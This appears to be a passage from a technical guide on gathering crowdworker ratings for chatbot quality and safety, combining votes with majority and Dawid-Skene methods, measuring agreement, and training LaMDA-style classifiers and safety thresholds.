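The most direct evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. About half of these AI-assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment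 decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most participants also used other chatbots, or lower, since the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

A rate of 1% would do little harm if spread evenly across workers, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a group as small as LaMDA's, a few such people could supply thousands of labels. Worse, raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote will then confirm those mistakes, and the developer will train a classifier to reproduce a chatbot's opinions after paying for human ones.

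Yes/no answers also make it hard to tell whether a rater used a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers often recognized AI text by its style, which a one-word answer doesn't reveal, and Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Very fast answers are still a useful warning sign of chatbot use or carelessness. Asking for written reasons on a sample of ratings can help here too, and developers can record pasting and tab switching if the raters consent.

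Blocking copy and paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell. On Prolific, they found no suspected AI use among people they had asked not to use AI, but suspected use was already rare there. Choosing a good platform and tracking each worker's record will probably help more than blocking paste or asking workers not to use AI.

Preventing crowdworkers from using AI does not guarantee accurate ratings. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers classified texts from published studies, with copying disabled and bot checks in place. They agreed with human coders less than language models did. Inattention or a lack of practice with the coding rules could explain this. In 2023, however, Pang and colleagues found that crowdworkers matched the researchers' judgements of chatbot responses 86% of the time,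 while GPT-3.5 matched them only 64.5% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so developers should test both crowdworkers and models against their own reference set before deciding which to rely on.

### Pay, time and harmful text

Low pay per task gives raters a reason to answer without reading. Pang and colleagues paid about $23 an hour, or about 16 cents per judgement, since judgements took 25 seconds on average. Nyberg and colleagues paid 15 cents for a task of five lines. At 25 seconds a line, a rater would have earned $4.32 an hour. To earn $23, they would have had to finish each line in less than five seconds. A single line may take less time to judge than a comparison of two responses, but five seconds is not much for reading a description of the situation and making a judgement.

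A response near the end of a 30-turn dialogue takes far longer to judge than one at the start, because the rater has to check it against everything said earlier. If raters earn the same flat rate for both, they have a reason to skim the long contexts, where contradictions are most likely. Pay should therefore rise with the length of the context.

Higher pay alone may not keep people from using chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used AI more often in longer and better-paid studies. Higher pay may not have caused this, since demanding studies may pay more and also lead more people to seek help, but the link with length suggests keeping tasks short.

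Safety raters also have to read unpleasant text. Google warned participants that the chatbot had no safety filters and might say inappropriate things, and it let anyone uncomfortable end the session. The pre-trained model's responses were offensive enough that Thoppilan and colleagues left the worst out of their paper. A warning lets people decline the work but doesn't reduce what the remaining raters read. Developers can reduce it by limiting the number of adversarial conversations per session and mixing in natural ones. They should also pay people who stop early, so that nobody continues in distress to avoid losing the fee. These measures may also improve the labels, because if the people most troubled by a kind of harm leave, those who stay may be less likely to label it unsafe.

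### A launch checklist

The right-hand column gives the symptom that is likely to appear if developers skip the step.

| Before launch | Symptom if skipped |
|---|---|
| Pilot the task with about ten people and time them | "Maybe" answers pile up on one question |
| Have experts settle the answers for a reference set | Raters agree with each other, but nobody knows whether they are right |
| Collect natural, sensitive-topic and adversarial conversations | The classifier rejects harmless replies on sensitive topics, or has few unsafe examples to learn from |
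| Reward testers for new faults | Testers report the same few faults, and users discover others |
| Include some long free chats | Test scores are high, but users complain of repetition and contradictions |
| Compare participants and raters with the expected users | Complaints come mainly from groups missing from the project |
| Test raters before they start | Many new raters fail their first catch questions |
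| Use catch questions with both "yes" and "no" answers | Someone who gives the same answer every time passes |
| Track each rater's work and cap the amount | Removing one person changes the overall results |
| State a rule on AI use and check for violations | Answers arrive faster than anyone could read the context, or different raters give nearly identical reasons |
| Set pay from the pilot's timings and the length of the context | Raters spend no longer on long contexts than on short ones |
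| Warn about harmful text and pay those who stop early | Raters abandon adversarial batches halfway through |
| Keep money back for replacement ratings | After exclusions, some responses have too few votes |

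## Combining votes and dealing with label noise

When several raters have answered the same question about a response, the developer has to combine their votes into a label. Two reasonable rules for doing this can produce opposite labels from the same votes.

### LaMDA's voting rules

Google labelled a LaMDA response sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of its five quality raters answered yes to the corresponding question. It labelled a response safe if at least two of the three safety raters answered "no violation" on every safety objective.

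A close vote on sensibleness makes the other quality labels harder to earn, because a rater who doesn't find a response sensible also counts as a "no" on the later questions. In this worked example, only three raters find the response sensible:

| Rater | Sensible? | Specific? | Interesting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Not asked, recorded as no | Not asked, recorded as no |
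| 5 | No | Not asked, recorded as no | Not asked, recorded as no |
| "Yes" votes | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Combined label | Yes | Yes | No |

The response is labelled "specific" only because all three remaining raters say yes. Two of the three also find it interesting, but it is labelled "no" for interestingness. If each rater who gets the specificity question has an 80% chance of answering yes, the response has a 94% chance of being labelled specific when all five raters get the question, 82% when four do and 51% when three do.

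The safety rule can produce a stranger result. Here, each rater thinks the response breaks a different objective:

| Objective | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | "No violation" votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical advice | Violation | No violation | No violation | 2 of 3 |
| No hateful stereotypes | No violation | Violation | No violation | 2 of 3 |
| No divisive opinions | No violation | No violation | Violation | 2 of 3 |

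Each objective has the two "no violation" votes it needs, so the combined label is "safe", although all three raters consider the response unsafe. If the developer instead counted each rater's overall verdict, the vote would be three to none for "unsafe". The description by Thoppilan and colleagues could also mean that the same two raters must clear a response on every objective, which would make this one unsafe. Anyone who copies the rule needs to choose between these versions.

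Developers can also change how many votes are needed to flag a response. Suppose that on one safety question each rater catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If two of three raters must flag a response, the combined label catches 78% of violations and wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of safe responses. If one flag is enough, the combined label catches 97% of violations but wrongly rejects 14% of safe responses. The better rule depends on whether missing a violation is worse than losing a safe example.

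### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer to the same question about the same response. It can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. In LaMDA's safety data, where about 14% of responses were unsafe, two raters who each flagged a random 14% of responses without reading them would agree 76% of the time.

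Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

In Krippendorff's example, two people give yes/no judgements of ten items. They agree on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 14 of one kind and 6 of the other. If we drew two of these answers at random, the chance that they would differ is

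Dₑ = (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. The two people agreed 60% of the time, but they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance.

Adiwardana and colleagues report 76% agreement on sensibleness for Meena, with an alpha of 0.42, and 66% agreement on specificity, with an alpha of 0.30. Researchers who analyse texts often require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Adiwardana and colleagues consider their figures reasonable because the questions are subjective and the published results are averages over many responses. This is a fair defence of a chatbot's overall score, since averaging cancels out many individual errors, but a weaker one of training data, where the model learns from the label on each response.

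Bae and colleagues report 85.2% agreement and an alpha of 0.41 for the sensibleness of the Korean chatbot for older people, and 66.5% agreement and an alpha of 0.45 for its specificity. Sensibleness has a lower alpha despite its higher agreement because raters found nearly all of the chatbot's responses sensible, so they would often have agreed by chance.

These figures also suggest that the two research teams calculated agreement differently. With yes/no answers, Dₑ can't be much more than 0.5, so if two raters agree 66.5% of the time, alpha can't be above about 0.33. The Korean figures would make sense if "agreement" meant the share of responses on which all five raters gave the same answer. Neither paper defines the term, so it is unsafe to compare the 85.2% with Meena's 76%.

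### What a majority vote can fix

Meena's figures are at least consistent with agreement between pairs of raters. If we read them that way, we can estimate how often each rater is right. Suppose that every rater has the same accuracy a, that errors are independent, and that raters are as likely to mistake a "yes" for a "no" as the reverse. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

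agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving this for 76% gives an accuracy of about 0.86, and for 66% about 0.78. A majority of five is right when at least three of the raters are right, which has the probability

10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵.

| Question | Pairwise agreement | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 66% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

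Five mediocre raters produce very good labels on these assumptions, but the assumptions are doubtful. LaMDA's instructions told raters to answer no when in doubt, so wrong "no" answers are probably more common than wrong "yes" answers. Independence is an even bigger problem, because crowdworkers read the same instructions and the same response, and the same thing can mislead all of them. This can happen even if, as *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) argues in defense of the assumption, crowdworkers generally don't know each other or see each other's answers.

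Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the responses, but misleading instructions make them wrong 90% of the time on the remaining tenth. The advice to see a doctor about a kidney infection could be in that tenth. Two raters would agree 82% of the time on both kinds of response, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. A developer applying the formula would conclude that a majority of five was right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 89%. Extra votes would not help, because they would make the majority more likely to be wrong on the tenth with misleading instructions.

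Even a unanimous vote can be questionable. In one published example from the Korean chatbot, a user says they aren't tired or sleepy, and the chatbot suggests a short nap. All five raters called this sensible, although at least in English translation, the suggestion seems to ignore what the user just said.

A much larger set of ratings shows how often a majority can disagree with expert opinion. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 American raters judge the chatbot's last response in each of 350 adversarial conversations from LaMDA's safety collection. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation. One safety expert labelled each conversation, and a group of five experts checked the label. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label in 34% of the conversations. The crowd chose "safe" where the expert label was "unsafe"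 in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Random errors can't explain a gap this large. If 104 independent raters were each right only 60% of the time, their majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The raters must have had something in common that the experts lacked. The experts came from a team that writes rating guidelines, so they may have known how to apply rules that the crowd found unclear, or they may have been stricter than most people. LaMDA's safety labels could have the same problem, since they cover conversations from the same collection, although the questions and the raters were different.

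### Weighting raters by their errors

A simple majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. Their method is still standard, and Sinha and colleagues describe how it works.

Suppose that three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, decide whether each of 12 responses breaks a safety objective. Here "yes" means a violation:

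| Responses | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 to 12 | No | No | No | No |

1. Start by treating the majority labels as correct. This gives six violations and six safe responses, so the estimated share of violations, p, is 0.5.

2. Use these labels to estimate each rater's error rates. Ana caught all six violations and wrongly flagged one of the six safe responses. Ben and Cleo each caught only three violations but never flagged a safe response.

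3. Use the error rates to reconsider each label. For response 7, Ana voted yes and the others voted no. If the response is a violation, the chance of those votes is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it is safe, the chance is 1/6 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.167. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a violation is

 (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.167) ≈ 0.6.

 Response 7 is now more likely to be a violation than not, although two of the three raters said it was safe.

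4. Estimate the error rates again, counting response 7 as 0.6 of a violation and 0.4 of a safe response. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. The probability that response 7 is a violation rises to 0.83, then 0.93, and eventually approaches 1.

The method keeps separate error rates for violations and safe responses. This is useful here because a "yes" from Ben or Cleo is strong evidence, but a "no" means little, since they miss half of all violations.

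If a rater makes both kinds of error equally often, the calculation amounts to a vote weighted by log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy. One rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and can outvote two who are right 70% of the time, with weights of 0.85 each. A rater who answers at random has a weight of zero, so the method can cope with a very poor group of raters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the raters are spammers. In that case, majority voting doesn't reliably reach the right labels however many votes it has, while the Dawid-Skene estimates approach them quickly.

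The 12-response example also shows that the method can be overconfident when data is scarce. The method's estimates reach certainty that Ana is right about response 7 and never makes mistakes, but she might just be quick to take offence. The method needs many ratings from each person, and it needs several people to rate the same responses. LaMDA's safety raters averaged about 1,250 responses each, which would have been plenty of data, but five responses from a rater would be too few.

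The result also depends on the labels the procedure starts from. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) notes that the procedure is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve but that may not be the best overall. If most raters misread a rule in the same way, the initial majority labels will be wrong, and the method will rate those raters as accurate and give less weight to the few who understood the rule. A developer can reduce this risk by including responses labeled by experts and keeping those labels fixed throughout.

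Sinha and colleagues propose a faster version that rounds every probability to 0 or 1 after each round. In their tests, it was up to about eight times as fast, with similar accuracy. For a few hundred thousand yes/no ratings, speed is rarely the main concern, and the unrounded probabilities help identify doubtful labels.

### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

More votes reduce the effect of random mistakes but do little about mistakes caused by a confusing rule. Developers therefore need to work out why raters disagree before they pay for more ratings.

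| Cause | Pattern in the votes | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Lone dissenting votes, spread across raters and responses | More votes per response |
| A biased rater | One person says yes much more or less often than others who saw the same responses | Retraining, weighting by error rates, or removal |
| An ambiguous response | Close votes among raters who usually agree | A clearer question, or a label that records the split |
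| A shared misreading | Lopsided votes that experts reject | Corrected instructions and new ratings |
| A difference of values | Raters stand by their answers after rereading the rule, and groups may differ | A decision about whose judgement should count |

After a user said everything was fine, the Korean chatbot replied, "That's good. Did you eat well?" All five raters called this sensible, but only three called it specific. "I'll call you later" got two votes for specificity, so a difference of one vote gave these similar replies opposite labels. Bae and colleagues suggest that raters split when a reply is closely related to the conversation but generic in itself, or the reverse. Telling raters which of these matters would probably prevent many such splits.

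A developer can easily test why raters disagree by showing them again some of the responses they rated a few weeks earlier. If their answers change, the cause is probably carelessness or uncertainty. If their answers stay the same, the developer can ask which rule they applied. They may have misread it, for example by thinking that any mention of a doctor breaks the medical rule. If they understand the rule and still find a joke hateful, they disagree with the other raters about the joke.

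Bias and values can be hard to separate. Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which annotators' bias against African American English carried over into models that detect hate speech. The annotators may have answered sincerely, but a developer would have good reason not to reproduce their judgements. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

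### Training on uncertain labels

A combined label of "yes" hides the difference between a vote of five to none and one of three to two. The developer can instead train the classifier on the share of raters who said yes, which would be 1.0 in one case and 0.6 in the other. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls this "naive soft" labelling and lists it alongside majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method. If s is the share of "yes" votes and q is the classifier's predicted probability, the usual training loss for one response is

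loss = −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when the prediction q equals s, the share of yes votes. For the three-to-two vote, training pushes the prediction towards 0.6, whereas a majority label would push it towards 1. Training on s can therefore teach the classifier that some responses divide people.

Vote shares from five people are imprecise. If half of all possible raters would call a response specific, five raters will split at least four to one about 38% of the time. A developer who uses vote shares also has to record skipped questions separately. In the first worked example, all three raters who got the specificity question said yes, but LaMDA's method of recording skipped questions would give a share of 0.6. The classifier would then be trained on a label that shows disagreement about specificity, although the raters disagreed only about sensibleness.

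The probability from the Dawid-Skene method can also serve as a training target. The method assumes that each question has one correct answer, so a probability of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the answer is yes, whereas a vote share of 0.6 means that 60% of raters answered yes. Assuming one correct answer suits a question such as whether a reply contradicts an earlier statement, but it fits poorly when people disagree about what is offensive.

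If developers know how often the combined labels are wrong, they can allow for the errors during training. Let m be the share of violations that the labels miss and f the share of safe responses that they wrongly call unsafe. If the classifier gives a response a probability q of being a violation, the probability that its recorded label is "unsafe" is

r = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

Training then compares r, rather than q, with the recorded label. Suppose the labels miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of safe responses. If 36% of the responses of some kind are labeled "unsafe", the formula gives a q of 0.5, so about half of them are really violations. Without the correction, the classifier would learn 36% instead.

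The error rates usually come from responses that experts have labelled. If these include only 14 violations and the crowd missed four of them, the estimated miss rate is 29%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 55%. The correction also assumes that raters are equally likely to err on all responses of the same true class. If they catch nearly every obscenity but miss most bad financial advice, a single miss rate will overcorrect for the obscenities and undercorrect for the advice. In that case, relabelling the financial responses would be safer than adjusting the formula.

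### More votes or more responses

Collecting five votes on one response costs as much as collecting one vote on each of five responses, if the responses already exist. When errors are random, labeling more responses is often better because the training text is more varied and many of the errors cancel out.

If errors are random and symmetric, a label with accuracy a carries roughly (2a − 1)² times as much information as a perfect label. At the accuracy estimated for sensibleness, a single vote is worth about 0.52 of a perfect label, a majority of three about 0.80 and a majority of five about 0.91. A budget of 30,000 votes is therefore equivalent to about 15,600 perfect labels with one vote per response, but only about 5,500 with five.

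The result changes if new responses are expensive, as they are when people have to hold long conversations to produce them. Suppose that each new response costs as much as five votes and the total budget is the same:

| Votes per response | Number of responses | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 2,700 |

Three votes do slightly better here, but these figures are only worked examples. They also don't account for misreadings that raters share, which neither more votes nor more responses would fix.

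With only one vote per response, a developer also can't measure agreement between raters or estimate error rates, and a careless rater's answers go straight into the training data. It makes sense to collect several votes on at least a sample of responses, and on all those reserved for testing.

Developers who want majority labels can save money by stopping once three of five raters agree, because the remaining votes can't change the label. With the estimated accuracy for sensibleness, this would take an average of about 3.4 votes per response instead of 5. But the developer would no longer have full vote shares, so this method suits simple factual questions better than contested ones.

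### Keeping disagreement or settling on one label

All these methods make it easy to treat a minority vote as an error, but for some questions the minority may be the people best placed to answer. Collecting more votes can make their view less likely to appear in the label. Suppose that 20% of potential raters belong to a group that finds a joke demeaning, and that everyone in the group flags it and nobody else does. With three randomly chosen raters, the joke has about a 10% chance of being flagged by a majority. With five, the chance falls to about 6%.

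Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to study such differences. They planned the group of 123 raters around age and ethnicity, and every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different conversations. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. Most projects collect only three to five ratings, which is too few to compare groups on a single conversation.

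In DICES, a rater who answered yes to any of the detailed safety questions counted as judging the conversation unsafe. Of the 36,400 overall judgements from the 104 retained raters, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues found that diverse raters disagreed much more often, and that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others.

The comparisons between groups need care because the results depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, the family of statistics that includes alpha, but White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of a group that chose its most popular answer. This may be partly because a group can score well on the second measure by giving the same answer to almost everything. The groups were also too small, at 13 to 25 people each, to represent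 everyone who shares their background.

Researchers can train models on differences between raters without merging their answers. Aroyo and colleagues describe earlier work in which Davani and colleagues modelled each rater's answers separately within one shared network. This improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. A dialogue developer could use such a model to find responses that most raters would accept but one group would usually reject.

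There is also a good case for a single label. A chatbot has to either send a response or withhold it, so if the developer doesn't openly decide how to settle disagreements, a threshold in the software will settle them anyway. Keeping every vote also means keeping careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues had to discard 15% of the raters in their 350-conversation set, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. If they had kept those raters to preserve diversity, the data would have shown differences of opinion that didn't exist.

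The large gap between the crowd and the experts can support trusting either group, depending on the question. The experts were probably right more often about whether a response broke a written rule, so on that question a developer should follow them and train the raters better. But 104 varied people may judge better than a few company specialists whether ordinary users would find a response harmful. LaMDA's safety task mixed these questions, because it asked about violations of written rules, but some of those rules, such as the one against opinions likely to incite strong disagreement, depend on how people react.

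Developers should use a single label when a rule has a settled meaning, and have experts decide the difficult cases. For questions of taste, such as whether a response is interesting, vote shares lose less information than a single label. When groups differ over what is harmful, developers should look at each group's votes separately and decide which responses to block, since no formula can determine how much one group's objection should count.

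Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between LaMDA's crowdworkers, and they propose that future work account for systematic differences arising from social and cultural norms. Such work is possible only if developers keep each person's answers along with an anonymous rater number. These records take up little storage, and they let a developer recount the votes later under a different rule, which is impossible if only the combined label is kept.

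## Training a classifier on the ratings and using it to select text

Once each response has a combined label, the developer can train the classifier. Google trained LaMDA itself to predict the labels and used the predictions to decide which responses to send and which conversations to train on.

### From a label to a training example

LaMDA processes only text, so Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each label at the end of a line of text. For the response "not much" to "What's up?", one line was

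What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1

The line contains the context, a word that marks the start of the response, the response, the name of the question and the label. Other lines for the same response end in INTERESTING 0 and UNSAFE 0.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict every token, but here it learns to predict only the final digit. The loss is the one given earlier for vote shares, known as cross-entropy. If q is the probability that the model gives to the digit 1 after reading the rest of the line, the loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when the label is 0. If q is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the label is 1 and 1.61 when the label is 0. If q is 0.99 and the label is 0, the loss is 4.61, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. (The model could also give some probability to the other tokens in its vocabulary of 32,000, but it quickly learns that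 only a 0 or a 1 follows the name of a question.)

If the loss applied to the whole line, a line with an obscene response and the label UNSAFE 1 would teach the model to recognize obscenity, but it would also make the model more likely to write that response. Applying the loss to the digit alone lets developers use bad responses as examples without training the model to imitate them. To train LaMDA to write responses, Google used lines without a question or label and applied the loss only to the response.

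### Why one network did both jobs

To write a response, the network processes the context and then each token of the response, and the program can store the results. To judge the response, the program appends the name of a question and reads the probability of the desired digit. Suppose the context has 300 tokens and the response has 20. A separate classifier of the same size would have to process all 320, whereas LaMDA would need to process only about eight more, two for each of four questions. Google also avoided keeping a second network of 137 billion weights in memory.

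Each line contains only one question, so LaMDA's answer about sensibleness can't influence its answer about interestingness. Huynh and colleagues found that models tended to answer "yes" when given several questions at once, and this format avoids that problem.

Using the same network as generator and classifier also has drawbacks. Developers who retrain it on new ratings have to check that it still writes well. The network may also give its own mistakes good ratings. If it generates the claim that Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró because it lacks information about when she was active, it will probably rate that claim as sensible for the same reason. A separate classifier might lack different information, and developers can replace it without changing the generator. Ready-made safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, now make a separate classifier easy to set up.

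### Filtering and then ranking the candidates

When a user sends a message, LaMDA generates several candidates and scores each one. The program removes those whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by

score = 3 P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

It sends the candidate with the highest score. In this worked example, the threshold for P(safe), which is 1 − P(unsafe), is 0.95:

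| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score | P(safe) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.99 | Passes, ranked second |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.85 | 0.98 | Sent |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.95 | 0.80 | Removed |

The score is the expected number of points when a response earns three points for being sensible and one each for being specific and interesting. Candidate A is a vague reply that is hard to fault. B scores 0.30 points lower than A on sensibleness but 1.05 higher on the other two questions combined. C has the highest score, but the program excludes it as too risky before ranking. If safety were a term in the sum, a response could make up for being risky by being very interesting.

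Thoppilan and colleagues chose a weight of three for sensibleness because it worked well for all their metrics, but they give no results for other weights. Sensibleness has more influence than its weight alone gives it, because a response that fails on it also counts as a "no" on the other two questions and can't earn any of the five points.

The same rule can be used to check the classifier. With LaMDA's labels, every specific response is also sensible, so P(specific) should never be higher than P(sensible). It is higher for B and C in the table, but those numbers assume that raters answered every question about every response. LaMDA predicts each label separately, so its predictions can be inconsistent, but a developer who finds many such cases should suspect an error in the classifier.

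Researchers now call the ranking step best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that this method needs no further training and works with almost any model. It does take more computing time, since 16 candidates require about 16 times as many new tokens as one.

### Setting the safety threshold

Thoppilan and colleagues don't report the threshold they used, but a developer can work one out from the costs of the two possible errors. Let u be the probability that a response is unsafe, S the cost of sending an unsafe response and R the cost of rejecting a safe one. Sending the response has an expected cost of uS, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − u)R. Rejecting is cheaper when

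u > R / (R + S).

If sending an unsafe response is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the program should reject any response with u above 1/20, or equivalently, with P(safe) below 0.95.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the responses with a u of 0.05 really are unsafe. Developers can check this by trying several thresholds on rated responses that they kept out of training. In this worked example, 100 of 1,000 such responses are unsafe:

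| Reject if u is above | Unsafe responses sent | Safe responses rejected | Total cost if S = 5R | Total cost if S = 20R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 9 | 209 | 809 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 45 | 145 | 445 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 180 | 220 | 340 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 450 | 465 | 510 |

Costs are in units of R. Of these thresholds, 0.20 is best when S is five times R, and 0.05 is best when S is twenty times R. The formula gives similar values, 0.17 and 0.048. The strictest threshold is the worst choice in the first case and a poor one in the second, because it rejects half of the safe responses to stop a few more unsafe ones.

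A threshold can also be wrong for ordinary users if the developer sets it on adversarial conversations. About 13.5% of the rated responses in LaMDA's safety data were unsafe, partly because many participants were trying to provoke them. Suppose that only 1% are unsafe in ordinary use. A classifier trained on the original mix will then overestimate the risk. The usual correction multiplies the odds, u/(1 − u), by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old:

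corrected odds = u/(1 − u) × (0.01/0.99) / (0.135/0.865).

The correction lowers a u of 0.30 to about 0.03, so a response that was well above a threshold of 0.05 would now pass. The correction assumes that unsafe responses in ordinary use resemble the ones testers provoked. This is doubtful, so it would be better to rate a sample of ordinary conversations and set the threshold using those ratings.

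The harm from rejecting a safe response depends on what the program can send instead. Rejecting C does almost no harm when B is available, but if C were the only candidate, the user might get a refusal. A developer who generates many candidates can therefore use a stricter threshold. Thoppilan and colleagues also suggest different thresholds for different applications, and developers can change the threshold without retraining the model. But LaMDA has only one combined safety score, so a developer who makes the threshold stricter for medical advice also makes it stricter for mild profanity.

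### Choosing text for the generator to learn from

Google also used the classifiers to improve the candidate responses. It sampled 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, rated them for quality and safety, and kept the 800,000 that scored high. It then fine-tuned LaMDA to write these responses in their original contexts.

The classifiers rated roughly 15 times as much text as the crowdworkers, who had rated at most about 170,000 responses. The fine-tuning also took much less compute than pre-training. For the largest model, it took 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with almost 58 days on 1,024 chips.

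The classifiers still kept some text that they should have removed. Suppose that 5% of the 2.5 million turns are unsafe and that the filter misses one in ten of them. The filtered set would then contain 12,500 unsafe turns, or about 1.6% of its total. This is much lower than 5%, but the generator would still train on all 12,500. The classifiers had also learned from ratings of LaMDA's responses, whereas the sampled turns came from people talking to each other online. The classifiers may therefore have been less accurate on slang, running jokes and other things that LaMDA rarely wrote.

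Using the same classifiers to filter training text and to reject candidate replies can make a consistent error worse. If raters mark advice to see a doctor as unsafe, the classifier removes such advice from the training text, which makes the generator less likely to offer it. When the generator does offer it, the classifier rejects the reply. Similarly, a bias against a dialect would reduce the amount of that dialect in the fine-tuning text and cause the program to block more of it in conversation. Before fine-tuning, a developer should read a sample of the rejected turns as well as the accepted ones, because the rejected turns show what the model will no longer learn.

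### LaMDA's scores before and after

Thoppilan and colleagues report the percentage of responses that raters labelled sensible, specific, interesting and safe. The quality scores come from the fixed contexts of the Meena study and the safety scores from held-out adversarial conversations:

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
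| 137 billion weights, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| 137 billion weights, quality and safety fine-tuning | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 billion weights, all fine-tuning | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |

For the largest model, fine-tuning for quality and safety cut the share of unsafe responses from 12.0% to 5.4% and the share that didn't make sense from 19.8% to 7.2%. Specificity rose the most, by 27.3 percentage points.

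The model gave interesting responses more often after fine-tuning because it gave specific ones more often, assuming raters skipped questions in the test as they did for the training data. Under that assumption, every interesting response was also specific, and the share of specific responses that were interesting was 32% before fine-tuning (15.8 divided by 49.8) and 30% afterwards.

The small fine-tuned model did better on all four measures than a pre-trained model almost 70 times its size. It scored 93.8 on safety and the large model scored 88.0, so it gave about half as many unsafe responses. The small model was also trained to use a search tool, but that step raised the fine-tuned large model's safety score only from 94.6 to 95.2, so it probably explains little of the difference. After all the fine-tuning, the large model still scored higher on sensibleness, with 92.3 against the small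 model's 81.8. Their safety scores were much closer, and differences of a point or so may be due to sampling error. A developer with a limited budget would have gained more safety from ratings than from a larger model.

### What these scores cannot separate

Google introduced classifier-based selection and filtered training text at the same time, and it also changed the shared weights by training them to predict ratings. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from selection and how much from the filtered text. The comparison also lacks a baseline without selection, because the pre-trained model generated 16 candidates, drawing each token from the 40 most probable, and returned the one that scored highest on a combination of probability and length.

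To separate the effects, Google would have had to test two more combinations. The table gives the scores for sensibleness and safety:

| Generator (137 billion weights) | Candidates chosen by probability and length | Candidates chosen by the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 80.2 and 88.0 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on filtered text | Not reported | 92.8 and 94.6 |

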